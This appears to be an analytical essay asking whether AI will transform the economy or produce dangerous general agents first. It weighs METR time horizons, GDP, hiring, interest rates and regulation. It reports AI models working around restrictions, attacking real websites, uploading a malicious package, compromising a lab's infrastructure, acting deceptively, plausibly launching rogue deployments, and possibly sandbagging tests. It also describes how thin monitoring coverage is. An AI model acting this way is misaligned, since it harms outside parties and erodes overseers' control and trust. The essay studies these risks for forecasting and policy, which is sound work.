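METR's assessment had a large effect on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that they were almost unchanged. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved them much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

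They interpret METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and combine several methods to forecast what happens next.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
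| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in those could move several rows at once. The full model also forecasts slower progress when it has to match a smaller speed-up in May as well. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. This could mean that AI is improving faster than the model allowed, or that the speed-up is smaller than 1.7. If Tadepalli is right about the cause, the second explanation is better, and the forecast dates should be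 later.

It is also uncertain whether automating AI research would lead to AI that is expert in every field. Reed argues that AI would still need data from other fields before it could match experts there. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, so its findings can't settle this. If Reed is right, the need for data would probably delay broad automation more than it delayed dangerous agents, since a dangerous agent doesn't have to master every field.

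### Why internal deployment is hard to see

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems, often before or without public release. A developer could automate research this way without selling anything to outside businesses. Suppose a company has a model that can do the work of 10,000 researchers and lets only its own staff use it. Because the model isn't sold, national accounts would record the chips and electricity it uses, but not how it differs from a much weaker model running in the same data centre. The company's revenue might even fall, because chips used for research can't serve customers.

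Outsiders can also learn about a system's abilities months late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it.

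The hidden systems matter for safety as well as for forecasting. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its finding from the spring that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR reached this conclusion after being given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A minimal deployment falls well short of dangerous general agency, because it might be easy to shut down, but it could start without any outside firm adopting AI.

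In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. When it later restricted its Astra model further, computing use for the Astra class fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Total computing use hardly changed, so an outsider who could see only the company's electricity bill would have missed the restriction.

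As agents take over more of the research, people also see less of what the agents do. In August Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about 20,000 of them (0.002%). A second system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and about 50 of those records reach a human reviewer. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

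A lab with better unreleased models may not stay ahead for long. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind recently caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks, although many observers thought its internal models were weaker. If better internal models sped up research as much as the largest estimates imply, OpenAI and Anthropic should have extended their lead. But DeepMind may have had other advantages, such as more chips, and its rivals may still be holding back stronger models.

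## Which has come first so far?

By December 2026, neither event had happened. AI was not doing a large share of the world's paid work, and no known AI system could escape human correction for long. But agents had improved greatly since early 2025, while the American economy had grown at a fairly normal pace.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon of a public model | About 1 hour (March 2025) | 27 hours (November 2026) |
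| OpenAI agents' unaided success on 2-to-4-hour research tasks | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Annual growth rate of US GDP | 4% (second quarter of 2025) | 4.3% (third quarter of 2026) |

### How far have agents come?

The 27 hours in the first row are how long a skilled person would take, and the agent might need only one hour. The two horizons in the table imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is longer than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, perhaps because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

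The human times are a weak part of the measurement. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise for the original version, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in these times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

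This changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals just over four months of progress. The error therefore matters a good deal for judging what today's models can do, but much less for forecasting when a later model will reach a given level. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

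Fithian found 2-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard for AI, so some early progress was less impressive than it looked on METR's chart. The rise since March 2025 started at about an hour, above that range, so Fithian's finding doesn't account for it.

A more serious limitation is that METR's horizons cover tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train a model on such tasks by automatically rewarding each success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

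METR has added a few tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on the design task, and Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving.

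Agents are also much less dependable on real work than on benchmarks. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. On benchmarks, they reach the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

Success on longer tasks has risen quickly even inside OpenAI. Between March and October, its agents' success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. If the next doubling lowered it by the same amount, the agents would have succeeded on about 24% of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, roughly their March rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. That fourfold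 increase in task length over seven months is about the pace of METR's trend, although researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

Naam finds much slower improvement when agents must succeed 80% of the time. So agents seem to be improving quickly at long jobs that they still often fail, and more slowly at doing short jobs dependably. This could favour some kinds of harm over ordinary business use, because most employers need dependable work, while hackers can try again after failing.

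### Which dangerous capabilities exist?

Finding and exploiting software flaws is the clearest case. By mid-November 2026, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, and because that share has not changed, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

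The count also includes much useful work by defenders. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. Because people can use narrow tools to look for flaws, the figures are evidence about hacking ability rather than about agents with their own goals.

Anthropic's models have attacked real systems by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. These models lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. They were also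 misinformed about where they were, so the attacks show that they could hack real targets but not that they wanted to escape.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

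A false police tip gives an AI no power, and nothing in these cases required long-term planning. More worryingly, nobody detected and reported the tip for two months. A habit of working around restrictions would also be much more dangerous in a system that planned far ahead.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

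The decision is good evidence that tests can catch some misaligned models and that a developer will sometimes give up revenue rather than release one, but it isn't evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra could have seized power. It also shows how safety problems can affect whether economic transformation or a dangerous general agent comes first. A shelved model adds nothing to the economy, but it still exists, and its developer might keep using it internally.

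Other abilities are missing, or at least undemonstrated. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

| Ability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Exists |
| Finishing checkable software projects that take a person a day or more | Exists, but agents often fail |
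| Working around restrictions without instructions to do so | Exists |
| Starting a small rogue deployment inside an AI company | Plausible, according to METR |
| Doing all AI research without people | Unlikely in September, according to METR |
| Holding out for months against people trying to shut it down | No known system can do this |
| Running its own chips and power supply without people | Does not exist |

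The first three rows cover only part of what would make an AI a dangerous general agent. The evidence on judgement suggests that current models would be bad at pursuing one goal for months, but it comes from a handful of tasks, and models that AI companies haven't released may be better.

### What do the national figures show?

America's GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that a full year at the same pace would bring, so output rose by about 1.1% in three months. The same report gives a growth rate of 4.4% for gross domestic income, which measures the same economy by adding up what people and companies earn.

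These figures are strong for a rich country, but not unusual enough to suggest that AI has transformed the economy. Quarterly growth is erratic. It was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The second and third quarters of 2026 together averaged about 3.2%.

AI contributed to the latest figure, mostly through construction and equipment. GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, even if nobody uses it. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, on the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. If each makes up about 2% of GDP, together they added roughly 0.9 percentage points to growth.

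Even that is too much, because many of the chips are imported and GDP excludes imports. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that a surge in imports of AI-related goods held growth down. BEA's measure of private domestic demand grew by 5.8%, but it includes spending on imported equipment, so it overstates what Americans produced.

The boom may also have displaced other investment. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. Rainey says data centres squeezed out home building, whereas Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. AI also did not account for all the growth. Consumer spending grew at 3.8% over the quarter, though it stalled in September (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*).

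These figures don't measure what AI does once it is running. When a law firm pays for an AI service, GDP counts the payment as a cost of producing legal advice. The benefit appears only if the firm produces more or better advice, or needs fewer people to produce it. Output per hour of work is therefore a better measure of the benefit.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, estimated in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He reasoned partly that official revisions had cut the number of jobs added in 2025 to 181,000, so the same output had come from less labour. The increase could be an early effect of AI, but output per hour in private business has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since 1950, and single years above that average are common. Productivity can also rise when firms put off hiring because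 they are unsure about demand.

### Has AI cost people their jobs?

The best-known evidence that AI has already affected employment is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2025. They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, America's largest payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In a November update, they estimated the fall at 16%. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

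The study compares workers within the same firm, so a bad year at one company can't explain the result. But the cause could still be something that reduced the hiring of young office workers at every firm, such as the steep rise in interest rates in 2022. Employment in these jobs also began to fall when AI could do far less than it can now.

Economists at Anthropic looked for the same pattern in a government household survey and published their results in March 2026. Young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Unemployment among exposed workers as a whole had not clearly risen.

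Even the larger estimate would be hard to see in national figures. If 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations make up 1.5% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.24%.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark, and they ruled out average effects of more than 1%. For "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average.

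They also estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. At that rate, saving 3% of a worker's time would raise pay by at most about 0.2%, so it is unsurprising that the study detected no effect. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do a day's work, so the study is much better evidence about early chatbots than about the systems of 2026.

The American and Danish results could both be right. If employers kept all their staff but hired fewer graduates, the number of young people on American payrolls would fall, but the pay of people already at work, which is mainly what the Danish study measured, would hardly change.

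Employers reported little change from AI in early 2026. In "Firm Data on AI", Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. A productivity gain of about half a percentage point a year would be noticeable but far from a transformation. These forecasts predate the models of autumn 2026.

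### Are the economic effects only late?

AI companies' revenue is small compared with the world economy but growing very fast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, or less than 0.07% of world output. If the whole industry earned four times as much as Anthropic, its revenue would be about 0.25% of world output.

Revenue can understate AI's benefits, since customers may gain more than they pay, or overstate them, since some customers pay to try AI that never proves useful. If customers gained five dollars for every dollar they paid to an industry four times Anthropic's size, the benefit would be about $1.4 trillion a year. By Davidson's arithmetic, that corresponds to less than 3% of cognitive tasks, far below the 20% mark.

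Anthropic's revenue, however, rose about 47% between the second and third quarters, fast enough to double every 5.4 months. If that continued, this one company would have annual revenue of half a trillion dollars after about 16 months and $10 trillion after just over three years. It almost certainly won't continue, since growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before. Still, a fast-growing industry can go from economically insignificant to enormous in only a few years, so we can infer little about 2029 from today's small share.

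There are other reasons to think much of the effect is still to come. Agents have only recently become able to do long tasks, and unreliability and the cost of reorganising may still be holding many firms back. Investors are paying for so many data centres that they evidently expect large future sales. But in the late 1990s investors also paid for far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time.

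If slow adoption were the only thing holding back the gains, early adopters of AI should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that didn't adopt it. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, but those firms may have been more productive before they adopted it. A stronger test would follow firms that were alike before some of them adopted AI.

### Whose predictions have done better?

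Ordinary growth in 2026 does little to settle the dispute, because both sides expected it. Suppose people who think the economy will change first had given ordinary growth a 95% chance, and people who think dangerous agents will come first had given it 99%. Ordinary growth should then move an undecided person only from 50% to 51% in favour of the second view.

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate ordinary jobs before research, but so far its largest measured effects have been inside AI companies. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while most firms in the early-2026 survey had noticed no effect from AI. This is only moderate evidence against their view, because AI cannot yet do everything a researcher does either.

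Christiano's argument has a mixed record. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers will pay for each generation of AI soon after it appears, as he expected. His premise that a system slightly worse than a very powerful one will already have almost as much economic effect looks weaker, because models that can hack about as well as the best people have not yet noticeably changed national output.

Forecasters who expect danger early have a mixed record too. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that the speedup AI gives Anthropic's progress is now five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam finds that the real research tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are less than one-hundredth as long as in the scenario.

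Both findings could be correct if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many small or easily checked tasks, with people catching its mistakes. Long, dependable work by agents would then matter less to the speed of AI research than it does in the scenario. If such work does matter, the gap Naam found is a reason to suspect that METR's estimate is too high.

Simple extrapolation has done well on time horizons. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

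Software is the one field in which AI has become both very useful and dangerous, so it offers a small-scale test of which comes first. Programmers were paying for AI coding assistants by 2022. Models could hack as well as an expert within about four years of that, largely because writing code and breaking it draw on the same knowledge. But they reached that level before anyone could find a clear effect of AI coding in the national productivity figures.

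## Would economic warning signs arrive in time to act on?

A government that wanted firm evidence before restricting AI could wait until AI had plainly changed the economy. It would probably watch GDP growth. This would work only if growth changed a lot once AI became very capable, and economists noticed within a few years.

### Growth with very capable AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public to make predictions about the American economy. Respondents first gave the economic growth they expected, and then the growth they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

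In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

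| Group | Growth expected, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress | Growth expected, 2045–49 | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects an economy with superhuman AI to grow about as fast as America did in the 1990s. The last ten-year period in which growth exceeded 3.5% was 1992 to 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. The economists who expected little change cited slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

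They were also very unsure. If AI progresses rapidly, their 80% range for growth in 2045–49 runs from 1% to 7%, so they think AI could outdo people at most work while the economy grows more slowly than it does now. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from how fast they expected AI to improve. Economists who agree about what AI can do might still expect very different growth, so growth is a poor guide to AI's capabilities.

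Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and it closed in February 2026, before that autumn's models came out. The forecasts could easily be too low. If growth reached 30% a year, it would be obvious without statistical analysis. But these are the kind of experts governments consult, and most of them would not expect the growth figures to look alarming.

### How long a change in growth takes to show

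Growth varies from year to year because of recessions, oil prices and much else, so economists need several years of data to tell a lasting rise from a lucky run. A common test is whether the rise exceeds two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical error in an average. If annual growth has a standard deviation of *s* points and its long-run average rises by *g* points, the number of years needed is:

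n = (2s / g)²

If annual economic growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a one-point rise in average growth takes nine years to reach two standard errors. The US output index in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 1.66 points for 1985 to 2025, which raises the time needed to eleven years.

| Lasting rise in growth | Years to reach two standard errors |
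|---|---|
| 0.8 points (the economists' rapid scenario for 2025–29) | 17 |
| 1 point | 11 |
| 2 points | 3 |
| 5 points | Less than 1 |

Detecting a one-point rise in growth would take about eight years using data that exclude 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic caused a slump and a rebound, and 21 years using data back to 1948. Growth may also not stay as steady as it has been in recent decades, since *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* puts its standard deviation at 2.7 points between 1960 and 1983.

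These waits are optimistic. After eleven years, a true one-point rise would have only a 50% chance of passing the test, and an 80% chance would take about 22 years. The formula also assumes that economists know the old growth rate exactly and that good years don't cluster. Economists could detect a change sooner by comparing industries that use AI heavily with those that don't. But GDP would show a change quickly only if growth had already changed enormously. It wouldn't help distinguish Jones and Tonetti's paths to explosion and stagnation, which look alike for 75 years.

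### Calm figures are weak reassurance

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a system with dangerous general agency will exist within three years. A year of ordinary growth should reassure the official somewhat, but the amount depends on how likely ordinary growth would be in each case. To take invented numbers, let it have a probability of 0.7 if danger is near and 0.95 if it isn't. The official's new estimate is:

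(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 16%

The estimate hardly changes. Ordinary growth would lower it to 2% only if the official believed that an approaching danger would cause a visible boom more than 92% of the time. Someone who fully accepted Christiano's 2018 argument might believe that, but someone who accepted Kokotajlo's would expect ordinary growth whether or not danger was approaching, so seeing it would hardly change their estimate.

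The official would learn much more from a boom, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 60% on the same numbers. But the boom might begin only after the point of no return, and in 70% of cases where danger was near, it wouldn't have begun.

### Faster signs from the economy

Other measures move sooner than GDP, though each has its own weaknesses.

| Sign | How early it might move | What could cause a false alarm | What it could miss |
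|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Within months of a useful release | Customers who try AI and then drop it | Models that developers keep for themselves |
| Hiring of young workers | Within months of adoption | High interest rates or a shift in remote work | Automation inside AI companies |
| Long-term interest rates | Years ahead, if investors foresee the change | Inflation fears or government borrowing | Anything investors don't know or believe |
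| Share prices | Years ahead | A bubble | Danger, if investors also expect large profits |
| Investment in computing | A year or more, while companies build data centres | Overbuilding | Better algorithms, and how developers use the chips |
| Capability tests | Before release | Good scores on unrealistic tasks | Abilities that nobody tests or that a model hides |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve American measures of this kind, including productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For each measure, researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate its values if its trend had gone flat after 2010. They count a reading above 95% of the simulated values as strong evidence of an AI transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two measures showed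 strong evidence, four showed mild evidence, and six, including growth, were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

Both of the strong readings could easily be false alarms. Capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research were both already rising before modern AI. The test assumes that trends went flat after 2010, so an old trend that merely continues can count as strong evidence. Watching twelve measures also makes a false alarm more likely. If the measures were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 46% chance of at least one.

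The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now extends its "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" study with monthly payroll figures from 25,000 firms. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2% in the least exposed. Young workers' employment did worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and showed no clear pattern where people use AI as a collaborator.

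That looks like an early warning, but economists disagree about the cause. The lab lists a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found the decline only in firms that adopted AI. It also lists studies by Lambert and Schindler, who could explain a fall in junior hiring by whether the jobs can be done remotely, and by Tucker, who found that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the figures would show only that it can do junior office work.

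Revenue leaves out much of what people gain from AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The report also puts 2025 spending on computing at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic, divided between research, serving customers and unidentified uses. That division would probably be a better warning than the total, which might not change if a developer moved chips from serving customers to running experiments.

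### What bond markets might know

Investors have a strong incentive to foresee large changes, so their expectations might show up in prices years before the changes do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the simplest model it is:

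r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or don't expect to be alive. When they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points, and an extra point of extinction risk raises it by one.

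Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth raises long-term real interest rates. They think share prices are a much worse guide. Rapid growth could raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction would also lower share prices.

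In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They argued that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. The second possibility is a serious problem for using rates as a warning, because investors can't see a developer's unreleased models. And if rates did rise, we couldn't tell from the formula whether investors expected AI to make them rich or kill them.

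Recent evidence makes even the direction doubtful. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model like the one above, the average fall means that investors expected consumption to grow about 0.05 points a year more slowly, or thought the yearly chance of an extreme outcome had dropped by about 0.1 points. (Extreme outcomes here include both extinction and the end of scarcity.)

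The falls could have happened even if investors expected faster growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that the falls were bad news for AI optimists. Andrews and Farboodi describe one possible explanation from Kung and colleagues, in which AI progress improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds safer.

In theory, too, interest rates could move either way. In a model by Maresca (2025), people who expect transformative AI push interest rates up well before it arrives. In a newer model by the same economist, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Governments can't use interest rates as a warning sign until economists know which direction to watch for.

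### Testing the systems themselves

Capability tests don't depend on adoption, so a developer can find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network before releasing the model to any customer. The next table extends the earlier calculation to show why that matters, using the same 20% starting estimate and, again, invented warning rates.

| Sign | Chance of a warning if danger is near | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
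|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Junior hiring | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Capability tests | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |

A warning from the tests is only slightly stronger evidence of danger than a boom in GDP. The tests are much more informative than GDP when there is no warning. If good tests found nothing, the official's estimate would fall from 20% to 5%, because such tests would usually detect the danger if it were there.

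However, the tests could catch the danger far less than 80% of the time. Testers may overlook the ability that matters, and a model that expects people to restrict it has a reason to do badly on purpose. If the tests caught the danger only 40% of the time, finding nothing would leave the estimate at 14%, the same as for junior hiring. Tests also have to cover the models that developers use internally, and outsiders have to learn the results quickly. METR's review of Anthropic's July models took almost four months to appear, long enough for time horizons to double.

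### What each order calls for

If people knew which changes AI would cause first, they could prepare for them. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible paths.

Forethought describes a path it calls a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets the AI improve itself very fast. The world then suddenly faces extremely advanced agents, with governments and companies much as they are today. Forethought thinks the most useful preparation would be getting ready to automate safety research, and perhaps arranging a coordinated slowdown to give people more time. It thinks most other problems could wait, because aligned superintelligent systems could help with them later.

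If AI turbocharges the economy first, it spreads through many industries before the most capable systems exist. During that time, people learn by trial and error how to manage agents of roughly human ability, many workers lose their jobs, and AI becomes a major political issue. This scenario calls for technical and legal rules for such agents, and for measures to prevent the concentration of power.

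In Forethought's last path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If those tools are good, governments will understand their situation much better by the time they face dangerous agents, but they may understand it worse if the tools mislead people. Preparing for this path means finding ways to measure which tools deserve trust, getting people to adopt those tools, and planning for more ambitious cooperation than is possible today.

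Economic statistics would give useful warning mainly on the turbocharged path. On the silent path, they would look normal until very late, even though preparation for that path has to start early. An official who sees ordinary growth also can't tell whether the economy is on the silent path or in the early years of the turbocharged one.

In December 2025, Forethought argued that the silent path gets too much attention, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing AI already seems close to causing important changes. Since then, the largest measured effects of AI have been inside AI companies. This fits the silent path a little better, though other firms may just be slower.

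Forethought also suggests that people could change the order, for example by speeding up coordination tools so that they arrive before superintelligence. That would be very valuable if it worked, but most such tools run on the same general models as other AI products, so selling more of them would also help pay for the next generation of models.

### Rules that don't wait for harm

A government that waited for economic harm would have to notice it, agree on a response and pass a law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. California moved faster, with its legislature taking up the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025 and the law taking effect in January 2026, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. But even in one year, time horizons would grow tenfold if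 they doubled every 3.6 months.

A rule written in advance can avoid much of that delay, because it specifies what a developer must do when a test result or a kind of internal use reaches a set level. The California law partly does this. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic abilities and respond to them. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

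Reports on internal use would cover what revenue, hiring and GDP don't measure. However, the law lets each company choose its own capability thresholds and doesn't require any company to stop when it reaches them. The public can't read the summaries. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute thresholds are easy to check, but a developer with better algorithms could build a dangerous model without reaching them.

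Company frameworks come closer to real triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it makes a generation of model improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. It called the first test a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. The second has the same flaw as GDP on a smaller scale, because it would take effect only after several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

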